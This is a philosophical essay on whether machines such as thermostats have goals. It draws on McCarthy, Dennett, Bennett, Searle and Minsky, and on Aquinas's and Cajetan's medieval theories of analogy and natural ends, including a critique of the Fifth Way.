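# Whose Goal Is It? Designer's Intention and Machine Purpose in Talk of Goal-Seeking Artefacts

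## What could it mean to say that a machine has a goal?

People describe machines in terms of purpose, saying that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm or that a chess program wants the centre of the board. Philosophers, engineers, psychologists and judges have all had to decide whether such sentences describe the machine, the people who made it and use it, or something that is true of the machine only because of those people. The problem is much older than the computer. Medieval theologians developed a theory of how one word can apply to very different things, and one of them, Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), also gave an account of how things without minds reach ends that they do not know. The thermostat has become a standard modern example, mainly because its inner workings are simple enough to leave little room for dispute.

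Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C. The heater is off and the room cools. At 18 °C a switch in the thermostat closes and the heater comes on. The room warms past 20 °C until, at 22 °C, the switch opens, the heater stops, and the room begins to cool again. An old wall-mounted model uses a strip of two metals bonded together. One metal shrinks more than the other in the cold, so the strip bends until it touches a contact.

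The device's switch moves at 18 °C and at 22 °C, and stays as it was when the room passes through 20 °C in either direction. Yet anyone watching would say that the device is trying to reach 20 °C. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses this feature of thermostats in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. His thermostat has a target of 68 °F (20 °C), and its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F. Someone who knows those two thresholds can explain every movement of the switch without mentioning 68 °F as a goal. The target does have some physical basis, since turning the dial moves both thresholds together. But a dial marked "18 to 22", or one with no marks, would work just as well. This leaves open the question of who or what wants 20 °C.

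### Four facts about makers, users and mechanisms

A goal is the state or result towards which behaviour is directed, whoever or whatever directs it. For a woman running along a platform, the goal is to be on the train before it leaves. The definition leaves open who or what does the directing, which is the point in dispute with the thermostat. Several different facts could make it true that the device "is trying to reach 20 °C", and they are easy to confuse.

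The designer, the person or group whose plan fixed how the device works, had an intention. An intention is an agent's commitment to bring something about, which guides what the agent does (theories differ on what more it needs). Someone who intends to paint the kitchen on Saturday buys paint on Friday and turns down a lunch. Likewise, the designer's commitment guided the choice of metals and the gap between the thresholds. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) noted that the beliefs and goals people ascribe to a program are likely to be close to what its designer had in mind, and he counted this among the reasons why such talk helps in finding bugs. But the thermostat's designer had only a general intention, that the device should keep any room near any number on the dial. The designer never thought about this room and had no view about 20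 °C.

The 20 in "it is trying to reach 20 °C" comes from the thermostat's setting, which a user usually, but not always, chooses on purpose. If the user turns the dial down to 17, the sentence becomes false, although the designer's intention has not changed. The sentence is not quite about what the user wants either, because the dial can be moved by accident. Suppose a guest knocks it to 25 with an elbow and nobody notices. Nobody wants 25 °C, but when the room gets stuffy and someone goes to look, they would naturally say that the thermostat has been trying to reach 25.

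Saying that a machine has a goal could also mean that it has a function, which is what an artefact or a part of it is for. A thing can have a function it fails to perform. A smoke alarm with a flat battery, for example, is still for detecting smoke. McCarthy asked about a thermostat whose wires to the furnace somebody has cut. He still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because a repairer would find that description useful, and because the idea of a broken temperature control system is different from the idea of a certain collection of parts. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, relies on function to describe the design stance. Someone who takes this stance towards an alarm clock assumes that it will behave as its design requires and predicts when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. The prediction fails if the clock is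 broken or someone fills it with liquid helium, but a clock that fails to ring is still an alarm clock. Dennett takes the same stance towards hearts and stamens, which no engineer designed. If he is right to do so, function cannot just mean the designer's intention.

The last of the four is the way the device corrects itself. Compare the thermostat with a timer that runs the heater for ten minutes in every hour. The timer's maker may have had the same intention, its user may want the same 20 °C, and the timer too is for keeping the room warm. On an average day it may succeed. But if someone opens a window, the timer still runs the heater for only ten minutes an hour while the room gets colder, whereas the thermostat keeps the heater running until the room is back at 22. Engineers call this feedback, meaning that the system uses the gap between its present state and a target state to correct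 what it does next. In the 1940s the first cyberneticists took up the question of whether feedback amounts to purpose. People readily say that the thermostat is trying, and it would be odd to say so of the timer, which suggests that self-correction matters a good deal in ordinary talk.

Each of these facts can hold without some of the others. Cutting the wires ends the self-correction but leaves the designer's intention, the setting and the function unchanged. The guest's elbow produces a setting that nobody chose. The human body keeps itself near 37 °C by sweating and shivering, though no user set it to that temperature. A mixture of these facts mattered in practice in McCarthy's own house, where the upstairs was too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was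 mistaken; a controller had "tried" (his word) to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. Here "tried" means that the controller did its part of the correcting and that the fault lay further down the pipe, which is what the plumber needed to know. The word cannot mean that the controller succeeded, and its use here doesn't depend on what the user wanted.

### An intention of the device's own

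Nobody denies the first four facts, that thermostats have designers, settings, functions and feedback. People disagree about a fifth claim, that the thermostat itself intends or wants the temperature to be 20 °C.

McCarthy defended a view close to this, partly, he admitted, to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. He credited a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, the thermostat has no other beliefs and need not understand the concept "too cold". He conceded that people can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs or goals to them. But he argued that an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person, and that the beliefs and the goal stay more constant across the whole range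 of possible thermostats than the mechanisms for measuring temperature do.

Dennett partly agrees with him. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour one can predict, reliably and extensively, by treating it as a rational agent. A thermostat barely qualifies, and he calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. He also points out that the same mechanism, attached to different inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. This is a problem for the idea that the thermostat wants warmth in particular, since its goal is a temperature only because somebody connected it to a heat sensor and a boiler. As the device gains eyes that can pick out shivering people, some facts about geography, and the job of choosing and buying its own fuel, it becomes harder to put to any other use. Dennett thinks that enough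 such additions would produce a system with beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, though the wall thermostat is far from that.

Bennett sets a stricter test. He agrees that we can learn something from treating a thermostat as if it had wants, but he holds that genuine wants must meet what he calls the unity condition: the description in terms of goals must bring together a range of behaviour that no single mechanical description covers. An animal after food may run, dig, swim or keep still, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds, but in each case it does what it thinks will get it food. A single mechanism with two thresholds explains everything the thermostat does, so describing it in terms of goals adds no unity, and Bennett rejects that description as false. He allows for intermediate cases, since a system may use two mechanisms or thousands. To support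 the condition, he appeals to how thoughtful people would react if they learned that one simple trigger controls a chameleon's strike at a fly. He expects them to withdraw the claim that the chameleon was pursuing a goal. This is only an intuition, though probably a common one. McCarthy's point about the range of possible thermostats does not answer Bennett, because he requires variety within one system and each thermostat has only one mechanism.

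John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, flatly rejects the idea. According to Searle, people say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that a door knows when to open because tools are extensions of human purposes, so it is natural to describe them with such metaphors. We cannot infer from these metaphors what is going on in the door.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggests in *Intentions*, a page of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), that having a goal takes persistence and some image or description of the wanted state. A ball rolling downhill seems to try to get round the obstacles in its way, but it has no such description, and the impression of trying is in the watcher's mind. Minsky uses the term "difference-engine" for a device that has both ingredients. It contains a representation of some outcome and a mechanism that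 keeps working until the outcome arrives. He calls it futile to ask whether such a device really wants anything, because the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert had shown that one can also predict the rolling ball perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. This last step is weaker, because one can open up a device to find out whether it contains a stored description of an outcome, and predicting the ball as if it had one doesn't mean that it does. The thermostat does have something of the kind, in the position of its dial, so by Minsky's two ingredients it has a goal. Bennett and Searle would dispute whether having a goal in that sense amounts to intending anything, and Minsky doesn't answer them by calling the question futile.

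We lose nothing by accepting Bennett's verdict on a wall thermostat, because anything we could predict from its supposed wants we could also predict from its two thresholds. The verdict would be much harder to accept for a machine whose workings nobody could summarise in a sentence. McCarthy himself said that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for thermostats and most useful for things whose structure people hardly know.

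A contrast between two sorts of purpose underlies the quarrel. A thing's purpose is intrinsic when it comes from the thing's own nature or organisation, as when a tree's roots grow towards water and the tree lives by it. It is extrinsic when someone else gives it to the thing, as when a person uses a stone to prop a door open. *Artefacts*, a page from the University of Sussex's Cogsweb project, illustrates the difference with an expert system, the kind of program that helps with medical diagnosis. If asked why it put a certain question, the system may cite the hypothesis it is checking, and if asked why it is checking that, it may cite some higher goal, but its answers end at the user's request for a diagnosis. A doctor's answers go further, to the wish to relieve suffering or to an interest in the disease. The thermostat's switch closed because the room was at 18 and the dial at 20, but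 the next answer already lies outside the device, since the dial was at 20 because somebody likes it that way.

The designer's intention and the user's setting clearly give the thermostat an extrinsic purpose. If the thermostat had an intention of its own, that would be an intrinsic purpose. Function and self-correction are harder to classify. The feedback is as much a part of the device's organisation as root growth is of the tree's, but somebody put it there for their own reasons. Still, the fact that somebody made a thing does not show that all its purposes are extrinsic. *Artefacts* describes an imaginary case in which chemists synthesise a complete human being, who would presumably have desires like anyone else's.

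### One word for several things

Even if all the parties agreed about what goes on in the thermostat, the designer and the user, they could still disagree about whether "trying" means the same for the thermostat as it does for the woman on the platform. Medieval logicians had a vocabulary for this sort of disagreement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy* gives its history.

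A word is univocal when it applies to several things in the same sense, as "animal" does to human beings and oxen. A word is equivocal when its senses have nothing to do with each other. The stock example was the Latin *canis*, "dog", which could mean a barking animal, a sea creature or a constellation. An English example is "bat", since knowing that a bat is a flying mammal doesn't help someone work out what the word means in cricket.

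Besides these there is metaphor, in which a speaker stretches a word with an established sense to something it does not properly fit. The favourite medieval example was the smiling meadow. Aquinas explains in *Question 13* of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae* that a meadow in flower is attractive in the way that a man is when he smiles. The metaphor rests only on this likeness, since the meadow has no face or mood and need not be connected with any person's smile.

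Finally, a word is analogical when it applies to several things in different but related senses. Here the example comes from Aristotle, who used the word "healthy" to explain how "being" can have many senses without being a mere pun. In the *Metaphysics*, as the online library IntraText has it, one thing is healthy in that it preserves health, another in that it is a symptom of health, another because it is capable of it. Medieval writers settled on an animal, its food and its urine. Written out, the three senses look like this:

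- A healthy animal is an animal that has health.
- Healthy food is food that causes health in an animal.
- Healthy urine is urine that is a sign of health in an animal.

The sense of "healthy" that applies to animals is primary because the other two definitions depend on it. Both mention the health of an animal, so nobody could understand them without already understanding the first. The first mentions neither food nor urine and can be understood without the others. Aquinas makes it a general rule that when a word applies analogically to many things, it applies in its primary sense to the thing that appears in the definitions of the others, and to the others in a derived sense.

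Whether a use is primary in this sense doesn't depend on whether it is more common or learned first. A child may hear porridge called "healthy" before hearing a dog called healthy, but the porridge sense is still the derived one. Aquinas draws this distinction explicitly in *Question 13*. He argues that people first applied words like "good" and "wise" to creatures, because they knew creatures first, but that what those words signify belongs primarily to God.

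A sentence that uses a word in a derived sense can still be true and informative about the thing it describes. Porridge has no health of its own, but its fibre and vitamins are good for an animal that eats it. "This porridge is healthy" is therefore a truth about the porridge, which a laboratory could help to check, even though it mentions the health of something else. Similarly, if "trying" applies to a thermostat in a derived sense, "it is trying to reach 20 °C" may be true, partly because of how the thermostat works, even if the thermostat has no wants.

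The choice among these options determines which inferences are sound. Aquinas objected to treating words about God as purely equivocal because every argument from creatures to God would then commit the fallacy of equivocation, with a word changing its sense between one premise and the next. The same problem can arise with thermostats. Suppose someone argues that anyone who tries for hours and fails is disappointed, that the thermostat tried for hours and failed because the window was open, and that the thermostat is therefore disappointed. If "tries" has the same sense in both premises, the conclusion follows, provided the first premise is true. If the thermostat's trying is of another sort, the argument equivocates and the conclusion does not follow.

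John Duns Scotus, writing a generation after Aquinas, offered a test for whether a word is being used in a single sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a word is univocal if affirming and denying it of the same thing produces a contradiction. "This porridge is healthy, though of course porridge doesn't have health" is not a contradiction. "The thermostat wants it warmer, though of course it doesn't want anything" also sounds like something a sensible person might say. This is some evidence that "want" has more than one sense, but not strong evidence, since people also talk this way when they are merely taking back an exaggeration.

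The rule about definitions gives a better test, which is to define what it is for a thermostat to seek a goal and check whether the definition mentions a person's intentions. On one possible definition, a machine seeks a goal when it works towards a result that some person intends. This definition includes human intention, as the definition of healthy food includes the animal's health, so the machine's sense is derived. Minsky's two ingredients suggest a rival definition, on which a thing seeks a goal when it contains a description of some outcome and keeps working until the outcome arrives. That definition mentions no designer or user. If it also captures what people do when they seek goals, then the word is univocal and the thermostat seeks 20 °C in the same sense as the person who set the dial, even if its goal-seeking is much simpler. McCarthy's standard, that an ascription should express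 the same information about a machine as about a person, also favours a single sense.

Searle is harder to place than he looks. He calls the talk about doors and thermostats metaphorical, which would put it with the smiling meadow. But the reason he gives is that tools are extensions of human purposes, and that is a real connection between the tool and somebody who has purposes. Food stands in a real connection to the animal that eats it; a meadow stands in none to anyone's smile. So his explanation fits the pattern of "healthy" better than it fits the label he puts on it. Aquinas's rule alone will not settle the matter, because he applies it to metaphors as well: to explain a smiling meadow one has to mention a smiling face. Both are derived senses, and they differ in what ties them to the primary one, a bare likeness in the one case and something like cause or sign in the other. (Later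 followers of Aquinas divided analogy more finely still.)

Does "seeks a goal" apply to people and machines in one sense, in unrelated senses, or in a primary and a derived sense? The second option, pure equivocation, is the least believable. Someone who has learned "trying" from watching people understands it the first time they hear it applied to a thermostat, but someone who knows only one sense of "bat" can't work out the other that way. Pure equivocation still belongs on the list, since a technical vocabulary can drift a long way from the ordinary words it started with.

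## How does Aquinas explain things that reach an end they do not know?

In the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that animals do not choose, and he considers objections to this view. A sheep that eats one grass and leaves another gives him little trouble. He replies that nature has fixed its appetite on that grass, so it no more chooses than fire chooses to go up rather than down. A hound chasing a stag is a harder case, because it seems to reason. When it comes to a crossroads with three ways on and smells no scent on the first two, it runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had worked out that the stag must have gone that way because it had not gone by the others.

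Aquinas replies by comparing natural things to machines. Following Aristotle, he says that a movement takes place in the thing moved but comes from its mover, so the mover's power shows in the movement. When reason does the moving, a rational order therefore appears in things that have no reason. An arrow flies straight at the target "as though it were endowed with reason to direct its course", and the archer supplies the reason. Aquinas says the same order appears in the movements of clocks (probably water clocks) and of all human contrivances. (The 1920 Dominican translation, reprinted in New Advent's *Choice, which is an act of the will*, has "engines", but the Latin *ingenia* covers any ingenious device.) Natural things stand to God's art as these devices stand to human art. So the order in the hound's behaviour is real, but the reasoning behind it is God's, and people call some animals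 prudent although they do not reason.

As evidence, Aquinas points out that all animals of one nature act alike. He makes the same point in his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, where he says that every swallow builds its nest in the same way and every spider spins the same web, whereas human builders vary their houses because they can judge a design and change it. This argument works better for the swallow than for the hound, because people also act alike when they accept the same simple syllogism, and nobody concludes that they aren't reasoning.

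### Two ways of intending

One question earlier in the same work, Aquinas asks whether animals intend their ends. The Latin verb *intendere* has a wider meaning than the English "intend". He takes it to mean tending towards something, which both a mover and the thing it moves can do. A thing may therefore intend an end because something else moves it there. Nature intends its ends in this way, with God moving it as the archer moves the arrow, and so do animals when instinct moves them. An agent may also intend an end by ordering its own movement, or another thing's, towards it. Only reason can do this, and Aquinas calls this intending *proprie et principaliter*, "properly and principally".

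Aquinas gives his reason for the ranking in the first article of the same question. The arrow tends to the target because of what the archer does, and the archer's aim does not depend on the arrow in the same way, so intention belongs "first and principally" to the mover. His example is an architect, or anyone in authority, whose command moves other people towards what he intends.

"Intend" follows the same pattern as "healthy". We have to mention the archer to explain what it is for the arrow to intend the target, but we can explain what the archer intends without saying that the arrow intends anything. Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, describes the view as holding that beings with reason act for an end properly speaking, and everything else does so in a lesser, derivative way.

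For Aquinas, intending in the proper sense takes more than wanting. Someone who intends health, he writes, wants to reach it by means of something else, such as a medicine. An animal desires its food and moves towards it, but it does not intend in this sense because it does not consider that it can get the food by moving.

Aquinas explains some transferred words differently. In the *Physics* commentary he repeats an old remark that the stones of an altar are fortunate, because people honour them but walk on the stones beside them. He explains this as a likeness to human beings, who seem fortunate when they are honoured but not when they are downtrodden. The remark makes sense without any fortunate person acting on the altar stones, whereas the arrow tends to the target only because an archer shot it.

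In these passages Aquinas uses the pattern of a primary and a derived sense, but he does not offer a theory of machines. He mentions clocks in one clause of a reply about dogs, and he does not say there that a clock intends to show the hour. A reader can extend his account of intending to clocks, since he uses the arrow as an example both where he discusses intending and where he mentions clocks. But he assumes without argument that the order in a clock's movement comes from human art, because he needs an undisputed case to explain animals.

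The two examples also differ in that the arrow gets its end from a user and the clock gets its end from a maker. The archer aims each shot, though somebody else may have made the arrow, while the clock can keep running after its maker has died. Aquinas has no separate account of the two cases. Explaining a thermostat would take both accounts, since the designer fixed how it works and the user picked 20 °C.

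### Three grades of acting for an end

In *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act for an end*, an article near the start of the same part of the *Summa*, Aquinas answers that every agent acts for an end, not only rational ones. If an agent were not fixed on some particular effect, he argues, it would not do one thing rather than another, and whatever it is fixed on counts as its end. The will fixes rational agents on their ends, and natural inclination fixes everything else. This is a thin notion of an end, which even a fire can satisfy. In *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas says explicitly that it makes no difference here whether the thing has knowledge. His example is a target, which is the end both for the archer and for the arrow's motion.

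For Aquinas, things differ in how they come to move towards an end. Things with reason know the end as an end and move themselves to it, because they have control over their actions. Things without reason do not know what an end is, so they cannot direct anything to one, and something else has to direct them. He divides this second group into animals, which are aware of the object they move towards but do not know it as an end, and things with no knowledge at all, so there are three grades.

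A sheep belongs to the middle grade because it apprehends its end but does not know it as an end. *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals*, a slightly later article, explains how this is possible by distinguishing two sorts of knowledge. A sheep has imperfect knowledge. It apprehends the grass through its senses and an instinctive power of judgement, and it moves at once. Perfect knowledge also includes knowing the thing as an end and knowing how the means relate to it. A person who has it can deliberate and then go or not go. Aquinas allows the word "voluntary" for what animals do, by way of likeness to the will, but he reserves praise and blame for actions done with perfect knowledge.

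A stone, a clock, a sheep and a person fall on the scale as follows.

| | Aware of the object? | Knows it as an end? | What directs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone falling | No | No | Its natural inclination, which God gave it |
| A clock marking the hours | No | No | The arrangement that its maker gave it |
| A sheep going to grass | Yes | No | Its instinct, which God gave it |
| A person taking medicine | Yes | Yes | The person's own reason and will |

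The stone is included because Aquinas thought that heavy bodies move towards a particular place. Weigel, who discusses whether Aquinas meant to include rocks and dirt, quotes him as saying that corruptible bodies tend towards a place where they may be preserved, "as fire inclines upward and earth downward".

The clock shares the lowest grade with the stone, and greater accuracy would not raise it, because the grades depend on knowledge and not on success. A person does not always act at the highest grade either. Aquinas notes that a man who acts on someone else's command, or under compulsion, need not know the end. A messenger with a sealed letter knows that he is walking to York but may not know what his errand is for, and with respect to that purpose he is in the same position as the arrow. A thermostat is harder to place than a water clock, since it responds to the temperature of the room.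 Aquinas would presumably put it with the clock, because he thinks of apprehension as something animals do through their senses.

### The arrow's flight and the tree's growth

Neither the stone nor the clock knows its end, but they have their ends in different ways. Aquinas explains why in *The government of things in general*, Question 103 of the first part of the *Summa*, where he answers the objection that a thing fixed on one outcome by its own nature needs nothing outside it to govern it. He replies that the necessity in such things is "a kind of impression from God", just as the necessity that carries an arrow to a certain point is an impression from the archer. But he adds that creatures receive their nature from God, whereas what natural things receive from human beings is added to their nature and is "somewhat violent".

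"Violent" is Aristotle's term for actions imposed on a thing from outside, as Owens (2020) explains in *Aquinas' Fifth Way*. Owens's example is Modestine, the donkey that Robert Louis Stevenson used to carry his bedding through the south of France. Modestine eats, breathes and looks after herself because she is a donkey, but Stevenson makes her carry a mattress by exploiting her need for food and her dislike of the goad, and she resists in small ways. Owens concludes that the archer is a misleading example of how God governs the world, because the arrow's flight, like the carrying of the mattress, is imposed from outside. When a tree pushes out its roots, the drive is the tree's own, and God's government consists in its having that drive.

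A water clock belongs with the mattress, although the motion of its water is not violent, since water runs downhill anyway. The clockmaker uses that inclination, as Stevenson used the donkey's hunger, to produce a record of the hours, which water has no tendency to produce on its own.

In his commentary on the *Physics*, Aquinas replies to people who denied that nature acts for an end because nature does not deliberate. He points out that skilled people don't deliberate either. A scribe does not consider how to form each letter, and a harpist who deliberated over every string would look like a complete beginner. People deliberate when they are not yet sure of the means, and nature's means are already settled. Aquinas adds that nature differs from art only because a natural thing's source of movement is inside it and an artefact's is outside it, so if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood,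 nature would make ships.

He then defines nature as the plan of God's art, which God has put into things and by which they move to a determinate end. Aquinas writes that it is as if a shipbuilder could give timbers something by which they would move themselves to take the form of a ship. The English version that accompanies the Latin has "impressed upon things", which makes nature sound like the archer's push. The Latin is *indita rebus*, "put into things", which fits the image much better because the timbers move themselves.

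Aquinas uses the imaginary timbers to describe trees and swallows, not an artefact he expected anyone to build. Still, the image shows that, for him, a tree has a maker just as a clock does. The difference is that the tree's maker gave it its own source of movement, while the clockmaker could only arrange materials that already had other tendencies. Aquinas does not discuss whether a human maker could ever do what the imaginary shipbuilder does. Owens observes that Aquinas presses the comparison between natural things and artefacts further than Aristotle would have liked, and cites a commentator who calls it an Aristotelian "mortal sin" to confuse nature with art.

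### From the arrow to the archer

So far the director has been a given: there is an archer, and the arrow's flight depends on him. In the last of his five arguments for the existence of God, known as the Fifth Way, Aquinas reasons in the opposite direction, from the flight to an archer whom nobody has seen. The argument takes up a few lines:

1. Some things that lack intelligence act for an end. This is evident because they always or nearly always act in the same way, so as to obtain the best result.
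2. So they reach their end by intention (*ex intentione*) and not by chance.
3. Whatever lacks intelligence cannot tend to an end unless a being with knowledge and intelligence directs it, as the archer directs the arrow.
4. So there is an intelligent being who directs all natural things to their end, "and this being we call God".

In the older English translation of Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, things reach their end "designedly", which makes the second step seem to assume a designer before the argument has shown there is one. Weigel's translation, "by a tendency", is better, because Aquinas says elsewhere that arrows and animals intend an end in the derived sense. Weigel takes the "best" result to mean only what suits a thing of that kind in its circumstances, as when a plant's leaves shade its fruit.

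The argument still has gaps. Weigel points out that even if every natural thing has a director, they need not all have the same one. Owens notes that the argument starts from things that lack awareness but ends with a being that has understanding, which is more than awareness. A chimpanzee can use a stick for a purpose without having an intellect. Aquinas would probably answer that, on his own scale, something else directs the chimpanzee too, so the search for a director must continue until it reaches a being with reason.

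The argument depends mostly on its third step, which, as Weigel remarks, Aquinas simply states. In Question 103 he supports it with a comparison from Cicero, that anyone who walks into a well-ordered house infers the intention of whoever put it in order. But people who draw that inference have met housekeepers, just as people who infer an archer have seen archery, and nobody has such independent experience of a director of nature.

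The main objection is that regularity in nature needs no director. Aquinas lists a version of it among the objections in *The existence of God*, the article that contains the Fifth Way. It claims that nature accounts for all natural things and human reason for all voluntary ones, so there is no need to suppose a God as well. Owens gives the modern form, in which mass and gravity produce regular orbits, a volcano throws up a beautifully patterned cloud of ash, and blind selection produces an enormous range of working organisms.

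Aquinas was already familiar with the idea of selection. In the *Physics* commentary he reports an ancient view, connected with the Greek philosopher Empedocles, that all sorts of creatures first arose by chance, and that those which happened to be fit for survival lasted while the rest perished. He replies that whatever happens always or for the most part cannot be due to chance, and must therefore be for an end. He concludes this too quickly. An orbit is regular because gravity always works in the same way, which is neither chance nor, apparently, anybody's purpose. Selection can also preserve useful organs so reliably that they appear in every generation, even if they first arose by chance.

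Thomists reply that the objection mistakes what needs explaining. Weigel shows that Aquinas argues in other works that a thing without reason has a fixed disposition towards certain effects, that it did not fix that disposition itself, and that something with knowledge must therefore have done so. Heat, for example, naturally breaks things down, but this is useful only up to a point and in a certain way, and heat does not set that point. *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, an article in the journal *New Blackfriars*, stresses that on this view providence works "in and through nature". God's direction is then not an extra force that physicists have failed to detect, and finding the physical cause of an orbit does not make the director redundant. The drawback of this reply is that the direction no longer explains any particular regularity. It explains why things have definite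 natures at all, and an objector can say that explanation simply stops with those natures.

Owens gives a different reply, based on what a goal is. The pattern of an ash cloud is a mere outcome, whereas a goal has to be in place before the action starts, as a standard that the action can meet or miss. Someone who announces a great shot but, when asked what they are aiming at, says "I'll tell you afterwards" has no goal. Owens argues on Aquinas's behalf that plants and swallows do have goals, and that since no earthly mind holds these goals in advance, some other mind must.

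The first half of this has some merit. Aquinas argued that mistakes are a sign of an end, because a scribe who was not trying to write correctly could not make a slip. A seedling that sends its root upwards does seem to have gone wrong in a way that an untidy ash cloud has not, though a biologist may say that "wrong" here means only that such seedlings die. The step from a standard to a mind is weaker. When the guest's elbow knocks the thermostat to 25 °C, the dial holds the target before the heater comes on, and no mind does. Owens could answer that the position of a dial is a target only because somebody built the device to treat it as one. That is plainly true of the thermostat, but Owens cannot assume it of a seed, because that is what the Fifth Way was supposed to prove.

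## Which kind of analogy fits a goal-seeking machine?

Perhaps people can truly say that a thermostat seeks 20 °C only because somebody built it to treat the dial's position as a target. That could also be just part of the reason, or have nothing to do with it. One way to decide is to write down what would have to be true of a machine, M, for the sentence "M seeks G" to be true, where G is a goal. The literature on analogy suggests four conditions:

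- Attribution: someone intends G and made M as the means to it.
- Proportionality: M's error signal stands to M's action as an unmet end stands to a person's action. (An error signal is whatever in M registers the gap between G and the way things are.)
- Common core: M's behaviour varies so that G results despite disturbance, and "seeks" means the same when people say it of a person.
- Metaphor: M is usefully like something that seeks G, and there is no more to it than that.

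No medieval writer stated these conditions for machines. They are what one gets by treating "seeks" as those writers treated "healthy", "being" and "wise".

### The doctor's scalpel

Attribution is the kind of analogy that lets people call porridge healthy because of what it does for an animal. Its best-known theorist is the Italian Dominican Thomas de Vio, known as Cajetan. He wrote his treatise on analogy in 1498, and it is available in English as *The Analogy of Names and the Concept of Being* (1953). Hochschild (2003), in *Analogy, Semantics, and Hermeneutics*, notes the treatise's reputation as the most influential and sophisticated account of analogy in Thomist philosophy.

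According to Cajetan, attribution always involves extrinsic denomination, which means calling a thing by a property that belongs only to something related to it. When we call medicine healthy, for example, the health is in the animal alone. If "seeks" works the same way, the seeking is in the designer or owner alone, and we apply the word to the thermostat because of its relation to them, regardless of what happens inside the device.

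"Healthy" is an awkward model for goal-seeking machines, though. Food is called healthy because it causes health, so a machine that sought goals in the same way would cause somebody to seek them. A poster that makes passers-by want ice cream does that, and nobody thinks the poster is seeking ice cream. Urine is called healthy because it is a sign of health. If machines sought goals in that way, anything that showed what a person wants would seek it too, and a shopping list with milk on it would be seeking milk.

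Another of Aquinas's stock examples, the word "medical", fits a goal-seeking machine much better. In *Selection from St. Thomas Aquinas*, an extract from his early treatise *On the Principles of Nature*, he explains that people call things healthy because of their relation to one end, but medical because of their relation to one agent. They apply "medical" to a practitioner who has the art of medicine, to someone who works without it, such as a midwife, and even to the instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the contrast to a remark by the twelfth-century philosopher Averroes.

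A scalpel is medical because a doctor uses it to do a doctor's work. It doesn't give the doctor medical skill, and it would be just as medical if nobody could tell its purpose by looking at it. A thermostat is related to its owner in much the same way. It does part of what the owner would otherwise do by tending the fire. It doesn't make the owner want a warm room or show that the owner wants one.

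The word "medical" also covers things that differ widely in how much they do on their own, from a midwife, who does a great deal by herself, to a scalpel, which does nothing until somebody picks it up. A thermostat is somewhere between the two, since it keeps working while the person who set it is asleep.

It is less clear whose intention the thermostat depends on. *How many kinds of analogous* points out that Aquinas required the various relations to lead back to something that is one in number, not merely one in definition. For the scalpel, that is the art of medicine, which belongs to the doctor who uses the scalpel, not the cutler who made it. This suggests that the relevant intention is the thermostat user's. But no user intended the 25 °C that the guest's elbow set. Attribution can cover that case only through the designer's general intention about whatever number the dial shows. So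 the condition should require only that someone intends G or something general from which G follows.

Cajetan accepted that attribution also blocks inferences. If everything healthy is an animal, and this urine is healthy, it does not follow that this urine is an animal. Knowing how people pursue their goals helps us somewhat in predicting what a thermostat will do, which it could not if "seeks" worked like "healthy". Someone who knows that people work longer when there is an obstacle in their way can correctly guess that the thermostat will run the heater longer with a window open.

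### Springs, menus and mice

Proportionality does better with such guesses. Medieval writers applied the Latin word *principium*, "origin", both to a spring and to a point, because a spring stands to a river as a point stands to a line. A spring is wet and a point has no size, but each really is an origin, and neither gets the name by being connected with the other. Cajetan held that this is the only analogy in the strict sense of the word. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same claim two centuries earlier, in the English Dominican Thomas Sutton.)

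Computers supply newer examples. Murray (2005), in *Talking about God*, points out that we run a command by choosing from a list on a screen, just as we order a meal by choosing from a list on a table. This is why people call both lists menus, and why anyone who has eaten in a restaurant knows how to use the one on the screen. The computer mouse, by contrast, got its name from its oval body, its long tail and the way it scurries about, and knowing about the animal doesn't help anyone use the device. Murray classes "menu" as an analogy and "mouse" as a metaphor, because only the menu shares some structure with the thing it is named after.

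By this standard, the thermostat's "seeking" is like the menu. The gap between 18 °C in the room and 20 °C on the dial is related to the switch closing as a person's wish for a warmer room is related to lighting the fire. The gap starts the action, and the action stops once the gap has closed (or, with this device, a couple of degrees later). Cajetan thought that this sort of likeness could support valid arguments, as long as conclusions about one thing are applied to the other only so far as the two are proportionally similar. That is a sensible rule for thermostats because it allows the inference about the open window, which depends on how the gap is related to the action, but not the inference that the thermostat is disappointed, which depends on what the gap feels like to a person.

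A defender of the metaphor account can reply that good metaphors support predictions too. But once a likeness is structural and reliable enough to predict with, calling it a metaphor adds only that the speaker would rather not take it literally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, medieval nominalists held a view similar to the metaphor account about analogy in general, namely that so-called analogical words were either metaphors or plain equivocations.

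The main difficulty for proportionality is saying what "stands to" means. The relation between a gap and an action can't be just any causal relation, because dust also stands to a sneeze as its cause. The natural answer is that the gap brings about action that tends to remove the gap. But this is true of the person and the thermostat in the same sense, so proportionality seems to rest on a common core.

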